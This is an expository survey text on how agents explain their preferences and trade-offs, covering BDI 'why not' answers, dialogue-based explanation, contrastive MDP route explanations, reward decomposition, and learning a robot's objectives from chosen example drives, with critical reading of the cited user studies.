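An agent with $a = 0.5$ buys a ticket, and one with $a = 2$ knowingly travels without one. An agent with $a = 1$ also buys a ticket, but only because the fine would cost it more. If inspections become rarer, so that the fine counts as only 0.8, the agent with $a = 1$ stops buying tickets, while the one with $a = 0.5$ continues. Before this change, these two agents could both have truthfully answered "passengers must have a ticket" if asked why they did not travel for free.

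### What a "why not?" answer reveals

The table lists the main answers to "why did you not do F?", where F is the foil. In the examples, the drinks robot has a few more abilities and rules than Davies and Esfandiari give it.

| Answer | Example | What it reveals about the agent's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No plan contained F | The robot has no plan for going to a shop | Nothing; the programmer may have decided against F or never thought of it |
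| A condition of F failed | The fridge was empty | Nothing, unless the condition records an earlier choice |
| F was available but less preferred | The robot could have served wine but ranked beer above it | Which option it ranks higher in that situation, but not by how much |
| F came later in the written order | It had a beer to deliver, but the plan for going to the fridge came first | What it will do when the same plans are available again, but not whether anybody wanted this |
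| It tried F and failed | The fridge door was stuck, so it ordered beer | It put F ahead of what it eventually did, through a preference or through written order |
| A norm ruled F out | It must not serve more than ten beers a day | It ranks the norm above its owner's request, provided that it could have broken the norm |

An observer can easily read too much into a failed condition. An owner who learns that the fridge was empty will probably assume that the robot would otherwise have brought her a beer from it. This robot would have, but a robot that prefers ordering beer to fetching it could truthfully give the same answer if the fridge was empty. To find out which kind of robot she has, the owner would have to put a beer in the fridge and ask again.

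Sometimes the agent has not performed the action yet. The Gwendolen agents of Koeman and colleagues can pursue several goals at once and by default work on them in turn. An action that the observer expected but has not seen may therefore still be pending, and the delay does not show how important the agent considers it.

### Finding the difference by dialogue

Ex-Plan and AgentSpeaX both work out an explanation from the agent's records without accounting for what the observer believes. In Dennis and Oren's method, the observer and the agent compare their versions of events until they find a point where these differ. Each has a trace of the agent's perceptions, beliefs, plans and actions at every moment, and the observer's trace contains what she thinks should have happened. Neither can see the other's trace at the start, but each statement reveals a little more of the speaker's trace.

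The observer begins by asking why the agent did or did not do something at a certain time. The main rules for continuing are:

- If she asks why it did not do something, the agent can reply that it did, or ask why she expected it.
- Whoever has to explain an action names the plan that produced it.
- Whoever has to explain a plan gives its conditions and how long each has held.
- The other side can accept each condition or claim that it was false.
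- Whoever has to explain a belief names the perception or the plan that led to it.

The conversation must end, because the explanations go back in time until they reach the start of the trace. Dennis and Oren also show that if the two sides disagree about an action, the rules allow at least one conversation that traces the disagreement to its source. The source can be a plan that one side does not know about, a perception, or a difference over which plan has priority.

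They describe the length of a conversation as polynomial in the size of the program, but the upper limit they derive grows exponentially with the number of plans. It is $g^{Tk}$ for $k$ plans, $g$ conditions per plan and $T$ moments in the trace. Actual conversations can be much shorter, especially if the observer only asks about claims she disagrees with. Davies and Esfandiari nevertheless object that she may have to work through a long chain of questions before she reaches the decisive one.

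In one of Dennis and Oren's examples, a robot such as a Mars rover has to drive to a waypoint, then to a second location, and drill for a sample there. It stops at the waypoint. The observer asks why it did not drive on at time 17, and the robot asks why she expected it to. She names the plan for driving on, and they go through its three conditions:

| Condition for driving on | Observer's trace | Robot's trace |
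|---|---|---|
| The robot is at the waypoint | True from time 14 | Agrees |
| It has the goal of reaching the second location | True from time 11 | Agrees |
| The terrain is safe | True from time 6 | False from time 15 |

She then asks why the terrain was not safe, and the robot replies that it perceived this at time 15. The method could handle the drinks robot in the same way. The owner would claim there had been beer in the fridge all along, and the robot would reply that it found none when it arrived. This is the same event Ex-Plan finds, but the owner reaches it by stating what she believes, so she doesn't have to hear about her other mistaken beliefs. In Dennis and Oren's examples, a second program played the human. Real people may forget a condition or misapply a rule, which their method does not yet allow for.

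### Whether a dialogue can reveal a preference

In the nuclear waste store example, the robot and the observer have different priorities. The barrels and the wall are both due for inspection, and the robot inspects the barrels. The observer asks why it did not inspect the wall at time 14. The robot again asks why she expected this, and she names the plan for inspecting the wall. The robot answers that it selected the plan for inspecting the barrels. She replies that the wall has priority in her version of the program, and the conversation ends.

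So a dialogue can reveal a difference in preference, if we count the order of the plans as a preference. Either side can ask why the other holds a belief and trace the answer back to a perception, but the rules provide no way to ask why one plan has priority over another. The robot also cannot say that it does not care which inspection it does first, because every plan must come before or after every other.

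The observer might not learn that her priorities differ from the robot's. By the end of the conversation, the robot knows her priorities but has not stated its own. If the robot agreed that the wall comes first but did not know that a wall inspection was due, the rules would allow the same conversation, word for word. Only the robot could tell that they agreed, and the observer might reprogram its priorities when all it needed was an up-to-date schedule.

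An observer who has no expectations would learn still less. If she asks why the robot inspected the barrels, it names the plan and its two conditions, that the daily inspection was due and that it included the barrels. She agrees with both, and neither of them mentions the wall. Priorities come up only if she already has a rival plan in mind. Even then, she should first check that the robot believed the rival plan's conditions held, since otherwise she can't infer from its choice which plan it puts first.

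## The navigation robot: explaining a trade-off between several aims

A robot whose program lists the barrels before the walls will always inspect the barrels first, however urgent the walls are. Many robots instead need to give up a little of one aim to achieve enough of another. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a robot that has to drive to a given place in a building. It should arrive quickly, avoid collisions, and keep out of areas where it would disturb people. An observer who sees it take a longer route does not know which aim it gave up time for, or how much more time it would have given up.

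The navigation robot compares its route with others it could have taken, and says how much it would have gained and lost on each. The coffee agent could say that the kitchen was "cheaper and closer", but it gave no amounts.

### One cost from several aims

The robot plans with a *Markov decision process* (the MDP of the title), which describes a problem where actions have uncertain results. For example, driving at full speed past obstacles carries a chance of collision that depends on how dense the obstacles are. An MDP consists of the states the robot can be in, the actions it can take in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the cost of each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A *policy* gives an action for every state, and the planner looks for the policy with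 the lowest expected total cost.

To get a single cost, designers give each aim a weight and add up the results:

$$C(s,a) = \sum_i k_i\, q_i(s,a)$$

Here $q_i(s,a)$ is the expected amount of quantity $i$, such as travel time, from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $k_i$ is the weight of that quantity. Doubling every weight doesn't change the robot's choices, so only the ratios between weights matter. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise requires the weights it infers from an agent's choices only to be equivalent to the agent's own.

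Developers usually choose the weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) criticises this way of combining aims because developers have to settle the trade-offs in advance, while they are still unsure about them, and because it takes responsibility away from the people with a stake in the result. An explanation at least lets those people know what the developers decided.

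Some aims are easier to explain than others. Travel time can be measured in minutes and collisions can be counted, but intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the designers invent a scale with a penalty for each kind of area. A total penalty of 7 would mean nothing to an observer, so the robot says how often it would be intrusive and to what degree, for instance that it would be "somewhat intrusive" at two locations and not intrusive at five.

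### How the robot picks its alternatives

Winikoff's method needs a foil from the observer or has to consider every valid one. Sukkerd and colleagues derive the alternatives from the robot's aims instead. They only use policies that are *Pareto-optimal*, which means that no other policy does better on one aim without doing worse on another. For each aim, the robot does the following:

1. It takes the result of its own plan, such as 12 minutes of travel, and sets a target that is better by some margin.
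2. It plans again under the condition that the new plan meets the target. It makes the weight of this aim small and leaves the other weights alone, so the new plan gives up as little as possible on the other aims by the robot's own standards.
3. If it finds such a plan, it compares the two on every aim. If its own plan is already the best possible on this aim, it says so.

Apart from some rescaling of units, the second step solves

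$$\min_\pi\; \sum_{j \neq i} k_j J_j(\pi) + k'_i J_i(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \le \theta_i,$$

where $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected total for aim $i$ under policy $\pi$, $k'_i$ is the reduced weight and $\theta_i$ is the target. A robot with three aims finds at most three alternatives. It shows each one on a map and fills in a template, which states what the alternative would improve, what it would make worse, and that the improvement is not worth the loss.

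### Two routes

Suppose the robot has only two routes. Route A takes 12 minutes and passes through one semi-private area. Route B takes 9 minutes and passes through four. Each semi-private area adds one point to a route's intrusion score, so A scores 1 and B scores 4. Collisions are equally unlikely on both routes.

The robot takes route A. If $k_T$ is the weight of a minute and $k_I$ the weight of a point of intrusion, then, ignoring ties,

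$$12k_T + k_I < 9k_T + 4k_I, \quad \text{so} \quad k_I > k_T.$$

The choice shows only that a point of intrusion weighs more than a minute. Asked why it took route A, the robot should say:

> This is already the least intrusive route. I could arrive 3 minutes earlier by taking route B, but I would pass through four semi-private areas instead of one. I decided against it because saving 3 minutes is not worth disturbing people in three more areas.

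The observer now knows that route B was open, what the robot gave up by not taking it, and what it got in return. She still doesn't know how strongly the robot prefers to leave people in peace. Three robots with quite different weights would all give this answer, and would part ways only if route B became faster:

| A point of intrusion weighs as much as | B takes 9 minutes | B takes 8 minutes | B takes 5 minutes |
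|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 minutes | A | B | B |
| 2 minutes | A | A | B |
| 5 minutes | A | A | A |

The template has no place for this information, but the robot has the weights and could easily add it. The second robot would then say "I would take route B if it saved me more than 6 minutes", which is 2 minutes for each of the three extra areas.

The margin in the first step also affects how much the observer learns. Suppose route C takes 11 minutes and passes through three semi-private areas. If the robot looks for a plan that saves at least one minute, it will find C, because C meets the target with less intrusion than B. It will then explain that saving one minute isn't worth disturbing people in two more areas. The observer can then infer only that a point of intrusion weighs more than half a minute, which is less than she would have learned from the comparison with B.

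Route C is also an odd comparison, because no robot of this kind would ever take it. It beats A only if a point counts for less than half a minute and beats B only if a point counts for more than two minutes, so it can't beat both. The method still allows it because it is Pareto-optimal. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that alternatives may teach the user little if they are too similar to the robot's plan. They recommend a larger margin, which the robot can miss at a penalty if no plan reaches it.

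They also suggest that the target could come from the observer. Someone who needs a parcel within ten minutes would then hear about route B, whatever margin the designers had chosen. The tool in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) goes further and, like the system of Krarup and colleagues, builds the alternative from the user's question. This is better for someone who has a particular alternative in mind, while alternatives built from the aims suit someone who only finds the route strange. In either case, the robot can keep its answer short by describing only the differences between the two plans, as *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) proposes.

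### Whether people could judge the robot's plan

Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations on 99 people recruited online, after excluding seven who gave invalid answers. The participants imagined sending the robot to deliver a package. Each received a list of prices that stood for their priorities, such as $1 for every second of travel. They did not know whether the robot's priorities matched theirs. For each of three building maps, they decided whether the robot's proposed route was the best available by their prices, and rated their confidence from 0 to 4.

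All participants saw the route and its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of them also saw explanations with one to three alternatives. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with the participant's priorities, and in the other half with different ones. The published statistical model implies roughly these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

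| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's priorities matched the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| The robot's priorities differed | 44% | 75% |

The paper says that participants with explanations were 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but 3.8 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). The probability of being correct rose by a factor of about 1.3 in the first row and 1.7 in the second, which is still a large improvement.

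The 44% result is the most worrying, because participants would have done slightly better by tossing a coin. They apparently tended to accept whatever the robot proposed. They were also just as confident in these scenarios as in the others, so they did not sense that anything was wrong. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points (interval 0.09 to 0.74) from an average of about 2.8, and here the extra confidence came with better answers. This makes the experiment more informative than Winikoff's study of trust, in which the robots never did anything wrong.

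However, participants could do well without understanding the robot's reasons. They had exact prices and could use a calculator, so if an alternative cost less than the robot's route by those prices, they could tell that the robot's route was not the best, whatever the robot was trying to achieve. They did not have to say what the robot cared about most or predict its next route. Participants without explanations had no other routes with known results to compare, so the improvement may have come from the alternatives themselves and not from the robot's statement that the gain wasn't worth the loss. A third group that saw the alternatives without this statement would have settled the question.

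### A separate forecast for each aim

The navigation robot plans with a model of the building that its designers wrote. Many agents instead use *reinforcement learning*: they try actions and keep to those that bring the most reward. Such an agent often learns a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action, its forecast of the total future reward if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then keeps choosing actions in its usual way. It takes the action with the highest forecast. The forecasts show how much it prefers one action to another, but not why. If a racing agent swerves, for example, they don't show whether it swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

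*Reward decomposition* addresses this by keeping the aims apart during learning. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, divide the reward into types that people can understand, and the agent learns one forecast $Q_c$ for each type $c$. It still acts on the total,

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

To explain why it prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, it subtracts the forecasts type by type:

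$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2).$$

A positive difference is an advantage of $a_1$ and a negative one is a disadvantage. For example, a learned version of the navigation robot might prefer going round an office to driving through it for these reasons:

| Aim | Difference in expected reward |
|---|---|
| Less intrusion | +6 |
| Fewer collisions | +3 |
| Fewer doors to open | +1 |
| Longer journey | −7 |
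| More battery used | −1 |

With a dozen aims, such a list gets hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it by finding the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. The disadvantages here total 8. Less intrusion alone counts for only 6, but less intrusion and fewer collisions together total 9, so the answer includes these two and omits the doors.

They then ask which disadvantages make both advantages necessary. Without the smaller advantage, only 6 would be left, and the longer journey alone outweighs that. The answer therefore includes the longer journey and omits the battery. The robot can say that it went round because this meant less intrusion and fewer collisions, and that it needed both reasons to justify the longer journey.

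Sukkerd and colleagues compare whole plans, whereas reward decomposition compares single actions. An observer can therefore use reward decomposition to find out why the robot turned left at a certain door. But its figures are amounts of expected reward, which are less concrete than minutes and disturbed offices.

### When the forecasts are wrong

The forecasts depend on how the agent learns them. In one earlier method, the forecast for each type of reward assumes that the agent will afterwards pursue only that type. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried this method in a small grid world with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. The agent stood right below a treasure chest and kept moving into the wall beside it until the game ended.

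The separate forecasts showed why the agent chose the wall over the treasure. Taking the treasure would have ended the game before the agent could get the gold. After a move into the wall, the treasure forecast was based on the agent taking the treasure next, and the gold forecast was based on it fetching the gold. The total counted both, so moving into the wall always scored higher than taking the treasure. The agent could truthfully give "I expect to get gold as well" as its reason, but it never gets the gold, so an observer who took this as a prediction of what it would do next would be wrong.

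Juozapaitis and colleagues use a different rule, in which every forecast assumes that the agent will then take the best action overall. They prove that the forecasts converge to the correct values if the problem is small enough to keep a separate entry for each state and action, and if the agent tries each action in each state often enough. For larger problems they use neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

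Correct forecasts can still surprise the designers. In a simulated moon landing, the agent received a large penalty for crashing and a large bonus for landing safely. The designers also added small *shaping rewards* to guide learning, such as one for moving closer to the landing pad. Near the ground, the agent's choices depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards for speed and distance, although one would expect avoiding a crash to matter most. An explanation based on the designers' description of the task would probably have named the crash penalty instead.

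### What the reward bars taught non-experts

The moon-landing explanations helped experts who already knew how such agents learn. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested whether explanations also help other people, in an experiment described in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) and at greater length in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They recruited 124 people at a university, none of whom had studied computer science or taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play a strategy game in which it controlled a tank and repeatedly chose which of four areas to attack.

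The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One saw bars that showed the agent's forecast for each of six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones. Another saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the forecasts. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants first predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did, along with the explanation if their group had one. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against what the agent's designers had intended.

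Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). The reward bars also had a significant effect when the researchers pooled the two groups that had seen them and compared them with the other two (p = 0.012). But half of the people in the pooled group had also seen the maps, so this is weaker evidence for the bars alone.

The scoring may also have favoured the bars. A quarter of the marks were for recognising that the agent tried to maximise its score. Participants who saw the bars had been told that these showed "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future", which nearly states the answer. Of the 46 people who mentioned this point, 36 had seen the bars.

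Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a fault in the agent, which is a better sign of understanding. The agent predicted large penalties for harming its own side, even when it attacked an enemy. During training, it had sometimes acted at random to explore the game and had hit friendly forts by accident. It no longer explored, but its forecasts still allowed for such accidents. Participants would have found this very hard to see without the separate forecasts, because the trained agent attacked its own side only when it had no other option.

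By Langley's prediction test, the bars did not reliably help. Participants did not get better at predicting the agent over the session, and which group did best varied from decision to decision. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. At one of these, someone in the control group correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with more information tried to take all of it into account. At another decision, nobody who had seen only the bars predicted correctly. Those who saw bars also found the task more mentally demanding than those who saw only maps (p = 0.007).

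### Trade-offs over time

Reward decomposition has since become a standard component of other methods. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several that combine it with other kinds of explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends it by dividing each forecast by time step as well as by type of reward, so an observer can see when the agent expects each gain and penalty. For the navigation robot, this would show whether it expects to disturb people straight away or at the end of its journey, which a single number for intrusion does not show.

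*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) addresses agents that take the weights as an input. A user can tell such an agent to give speed a weight of 0.75 and energy 0.25. She then knows its preference, but not how the agent acts on it. In one example, a simulated two-legged robot can take long leaps, which are fast but use a lot of energy, or short strides, which save energy but are slow.

To find out which behaviours serve which aim, they record the agent under fixed weights, cut the recordings into pieces of 20 steps, and group similar pieces together. They train one new agent to imitate all the recordings, and then others that each have one group of pieces missing from their training data. If the agent without leaps is slower but uses less energy, leaping matters to the trade-off. If removing a group makes the agent worse at everything, the likely reason is poor training data. With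 two aims, their score for how much a group matters is meant to be

$$\left| w_1 \Delta R^1 - w_2 \Delta R^2 \right|,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of aim $i$ and $\Delta R^i$ is the relative loss of reward on it. (The printed formula has $\Delta R^1$ twice, presumably by mistake, since the score would then always be zero for equal weights.)

Unlike bars and weights, this links an aim to a way of moving that the observer can see. The explanation is indirect, though, because the new agents are imitations. Removing leaps from their training data shows what an agent does if it has never seen a leap, which may not explain why the original agent leaps. Rajapakse and colleagues consider explanations of agents with several aims scarce, and note that most existing work helps users choose between finished policies.

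### Whether the numbers mean anything to a lay observer

Someone who meets the navigation robot in a corridor may have little use for an exact weight. If the robot tells her that a point of intrusion counts as much as two minutes, she has to know what a point is and apply the ratio to the routes in front of her. The experiment with reward bars supports this objection, since people found the bars demanding and often predicted no better with them.

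One reply is that the robot can use the weights without mentioning them. It can say how many minutes it would save and how many more areas it would disturb, which are both easy to picture. It can also give the break-even point by saying "I would take route B if it saved me more than 6 minutes", which contains all the information in the weight without making the observer calculate anything.

The results of Sukkerd and colleagues support this reply only in part. Their participants could understand and use the comparisons, but they were not typical visitors, because they had to have completed over 50,000 online tasks and passed a test on applying the prices. Most people have never decided what an undisturbed office is worth to them in dollars. They may well find it easier to judge whether saving three minutes is worth disturbing three offices than to put a price on each, but neither experiment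 tested this.

Anderson and colleagues also found that explanations could hinder observers at easy decisions, where most of the control group already predicted correctly. They suggest giving explanations on demand. A robot could start with the comparison in minutes and areas, add the break-even point if the observer asks what would have changed the robot's choice, and keep the full list of differences for an engineer.

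### Agents without separate aims

A harder objection to answer is that a learned agent may have no separate aims to report. If its training combined everything into one reward, it has only one forecast for each action, so it has no separate forecasts for each aim to subtract when comparing two actions.

Designers can often avoid this. In practice, rewards tend to be sums of several terms, and Juozapaitis and colleagues only had to make the simulator report the terms separately. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to a broad class of *actor-critic* methods, in which one part of the agent chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. Where the code combines the terms into a single reward, *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model split the code into components and name each one. These methods don't help if the reward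 is a single judgement from the start, such as a person's approval or disapproval of what the agent did.

As with the coffee agent's attributes, separate forecasts explain a choice only if the agent used them to make it. The agents of Juozapaitis and colleagues do use them, adding up the forecasts for each action and taking the action with the highest total. In an actor-critic agent, the forecasts guide the training of the part that chooses actions, but that part doesn't use them when it chooses, and it may not have learned to follow them exactly.

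*Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports such a gap in agents built on language models. In a grid world and a simulated online shop, the researchers could tell from a model's internal activity which actions would lead to better results, but the agents did not reliably choose those actions. When the researchers strengthened the influence of this information, the agents did better. The study covers only these two settings, and its findings may not apply to other models, but it gives a good reason not to treat a value found inside an agent as its reason for acting.

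If an agent has no usable components, an observer can still examine what it does. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users search recordings of an agent's behaviour without access to its program. Someone studying a simulated car can ask for clips in which it moves from the first lane to the fourth, then narrow the search to those in which it stays behind another car as it does so. In one user study, people without technical training could write and understand such queries. In another, people with some knowledge of AI were better at finding an agent's faults with this system than with a fixed selection of clips. However, the clips show only behaviour, so users have to work out for themselves which aims the car was trading off.

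## The driving agent: learning preferences from chosen examples

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated car that picks a few short drives to show a passenger, so she doesn't have to search recordings for the revealing moments herself. The car gives no reasons for its behaviour, but it chooses drives that let her work out its priorities and anticipate what it will do in traffic she hasn't seen it handle.

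In one example, a passenger is riding in a car that has to change lanes quickly before a turn. The car suddenly brakes and merges behind another vehicle. If she knows that the car puts safety far above speed, she will expect this, but if she doesn't, it may frighten her.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* reverses reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and looking for a reward function that would account for it. Its usual purpose is to let a machine learn what a person wants, but Huang and colleagues swap the roles, so that a person learns the machine's reward function.

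Their car's reward depends on five features of a drive: how close the car comes to another vehicle, how sharply it changes speed, how far it departs from its initial speed, how much it turns, and how far it is from its goal. With $\phi(\xi)$ for the features of a drive $\xi$ and $\theta$ for their weights, the car takes the drive with the highest value of

$$\theta^\top \phi(\xi).$$

They assume that the passenger knows which features matter but not their weights, much like an observer of the navigation robot who knows its aims but not its trade-offs. She starts with a probability for each possible set of weights. After seeing drives $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$, she multiplies each probability by how likely those drives would be if the weights were right, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

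$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta).$$

### Why the choice of examples matters

Suppose that the passenger considers only two kinds of car, defensive and aggressive, and thinks them equally likely. The car needs to move into the right lane, where another vehicle is driving, and it brakes and merges behind. A defensive car would do this with probability 0.9. If the gap ahead of the other vehicle is tight, even an aggressive car would do it half the time. The probability that the car is defensive then rises to

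$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.45}{0.70} \approx 0.64.$$

Now suppose that the gap is a little wider, so that an aggressive car would nearly always take it and would brake only one time in ten. The same manoeuvre raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.45}{0.50} = 0.9.$$

The difference comes entirely from what the other kind of car would have done. If the lane is empty, both kinds merge in the same way and the passenger learns nothing, however often she watches:

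| Right lane | Chance that a defensive car does this | Chance that an aggressive car does this | Belief that the car is defensive, after one act | Acts needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | No number is enough |
| Tight gap ahead of the other vehicle | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 4 |
| Wider gap ahead of the other vehicle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Someone who has ridden in the car for hours, but only on quiet roads, may therefore still not know how it trades safety against speed, and could learn more from one well-chosen drive.

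### How the car chooses

Huang and colleagues' car can choose from 21,216 traffic situations, each with three lanes and one other vehicle. At each step, it picks the situation in which the car's best drive would most increase the passenger's belief in the true weights. It stops after ten drives, or earlier if no further drive would help.

To do this, the car needs a model of how the passenger learns. A perfect learner would rule out every set of weights under which the drive she saw was not the best. She would need only one drive, because the car can find a situation in which every set of weights other than its own would lead to a slightly different drive. Real people cannot see such small differences.

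Huang and colleagues therefore tried several models of less exact learners. Some learners rule out a set of weights only if it would have led to a clearly different drive. Others never rule anything out, but consider a set of weights less likely the more its best drive differs from the one they saw. Each model measures the difference between drives by their reward, the car's position on the road, or the type of manoeuvre, such as merging ahead of the other vehicle or behind it.

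A car that chooses examples in this way keeps track of what its observer believes. In people, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others is called *theory of mind*. Computer scientists now study it too, and *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) collects short papers from a workshop on it. In one of them, Moumita Choudhury, Shuwa Miura and Shlomo Zilberstein propose using a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning for policy summarisation, which means conveying how an agent behaves without showing everything it does.

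### What the passengers learned

In the user study, 191 people recruited online each watched the drives that one of the methods had chosen. Huang and colleagues excluded 30 who could not name the car's two possible goals afterwards, which left 161. People can't be expected to write down a set of weights, so the study tested whether participants could recognise the car's driving. For each of six new traffic situations, they picked which of four possible drives best matched the car's style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was the confidence rating if it was correct and minus that rating if it was wrong.

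The most successful model assumed that people compare positions on the road and rule out weights that would have led to a clearly different drive. People taught with examples chosen using this model did better than those taught with the single drive meant for a perfect learner (p = 0.025). This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers picked the best of five models after seeing the scores, and a standard correction would raise the p-value to 0.125. Most of the other models did little better than the perfect learner's single drive.

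The number of drives had almost no correlation with performance (0.03), which fits the idea that a few informative examples teach more than many ordinary ones. But another 28 people watched eight drives from random situations, as if they had simply ridden along, and the best model's examples did not lead to significantly better performance than these random drives (p = 0.23).

When the researchers looked for the reason, they found that people did well on a manoeuvre if they had seen an example of it. People who had seen the car merge ahead of another vehicle but never behind one did worse on merging behind than people who had seen neither. They apparently concluded that the car always merges ahead. A passenger who updated her beliefs about the car's trade-offs would not make this mistake, because she would realise that the same car might drop back if the gap were smaller.

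So Huang and colleagues made the car add examples until it had shown every type of manoeuvre. In a follow-up with 53 more people, the best model with these additions beat the random drives (p = 0.049). Random drives that covered every manoeuvre did not beat them significantly (p = 0.159), but this doesn't establish that the model was better than coverage alone. The paper also reports a marginal overall effect of coverage (p = 0.07), although the printed test statistic would normally give about 0.18. The study is good evidence that people learn from examples differently from a Bayesian observer, but weaker evidence that the car's choice of examples helped them.

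### A preference or a mistake

A car that brakes whenever another vehicle is near may prefer to drive defensively, or it may prefer to drive aggressively but do so badly, for example because it misjudges gaps. To infer the car's preferences, an observer has to know how well it pursues them, but she sees only the behaviour that preferences and skill produce together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that she cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

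They divide an agent into a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its errors. An explanation of the agent's behaviour $\pi$ is a pair $(p, R)$ with

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

They also assume the best case for the observer, in which she already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so no further example could teach her anything.

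Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour $\pi$, so an agent that behaves this way could want anything.

This matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the agent. Her *regret* is the amount by which she falls short of the best outcome for the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever she does, there is a reward function compatible with everything she knows for which her regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

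It matters much less to a passenger who only wants to anticipate the car, because all the pairs that fit the complete behaviour predict the same driving.

### Explanations that fit perfectly

Most people would dismiss a planner that ignores its reward as a trick, and would expect a preference for simple explanations to get rid of it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not. They consider several *degenerate* pairs, which fit any behaviour and which hardly anyone would accept. Applied to a car that brakes and merges behind, they look like this:

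| Pair | What the car wants | How it pursues this |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible: $(p, R)$ | Safety more than speed | It plans well |
| Indifferent: $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Nothing | It would drive this way whatever it wanted |
| Greedy: $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | In each situation, to do exactly what it does | It takes the act with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy: $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | In each situation, not to do what it does | It takes the act with the lowest immediate reward |
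| Reversed: $(-p, -R)$ | Danger more than speed | It plans just as well, but for the opposite of what it wants |

The last pair works for any agent. They define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so a reversed planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Give it the opposite reward and the two reversals cancel out:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

The reversed car drives perfectly competently. It prefers to crash but fails every time, so observers can never distinguish it from a careful car by watching it drive.

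The greedy explanation is less strange than it looks, because some people in the driving study seem to have settled on something like it. After seeing a car merge ahead, they decided that merging ahead is simply what that car does.

### How far simplicity helps

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, which they write as $K$. Their argument has three steps:

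1. Any explanation that fits the behaviour can be used to generate it, by running the planner on the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. The first three degenerate pairs consist of a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. So they are hardly longer than that description.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.

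For the indifferent pair and any other pair $(p, R)$ that fits, this means

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c,$$

where $c$ is a small constant. The reversed pair adds only two minus signs to the sensible one, so their lengths are almost the same and simplicity cannot choose between them.

The result depends on using a reasonable programming language. In a language rigged so that a single character stands for the sensible pair, that pair would be the simplest. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting the program's running time leaves the indifferent pair about as good as before, and the greedy and anti-greedy pairs too if the planner has access to the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect similar tricks to get around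 that requirement.

They also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human being is longer than the degenerate ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answers. A sensible account of a person has to specify all of her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, between cultures and even from one conversation to the next, so her behaviour alone does not determine these details. Nobody has found a simple procedure for separating wants from errors, although philosophers have worked on rationality for thousands of years.

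The conjecture is less convincing for a car. If the car's program really consists of five weights and a search for the best drive, that program is probably close to the shortest description of its behaviour. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, so simplicity would give no reason to prefer it.

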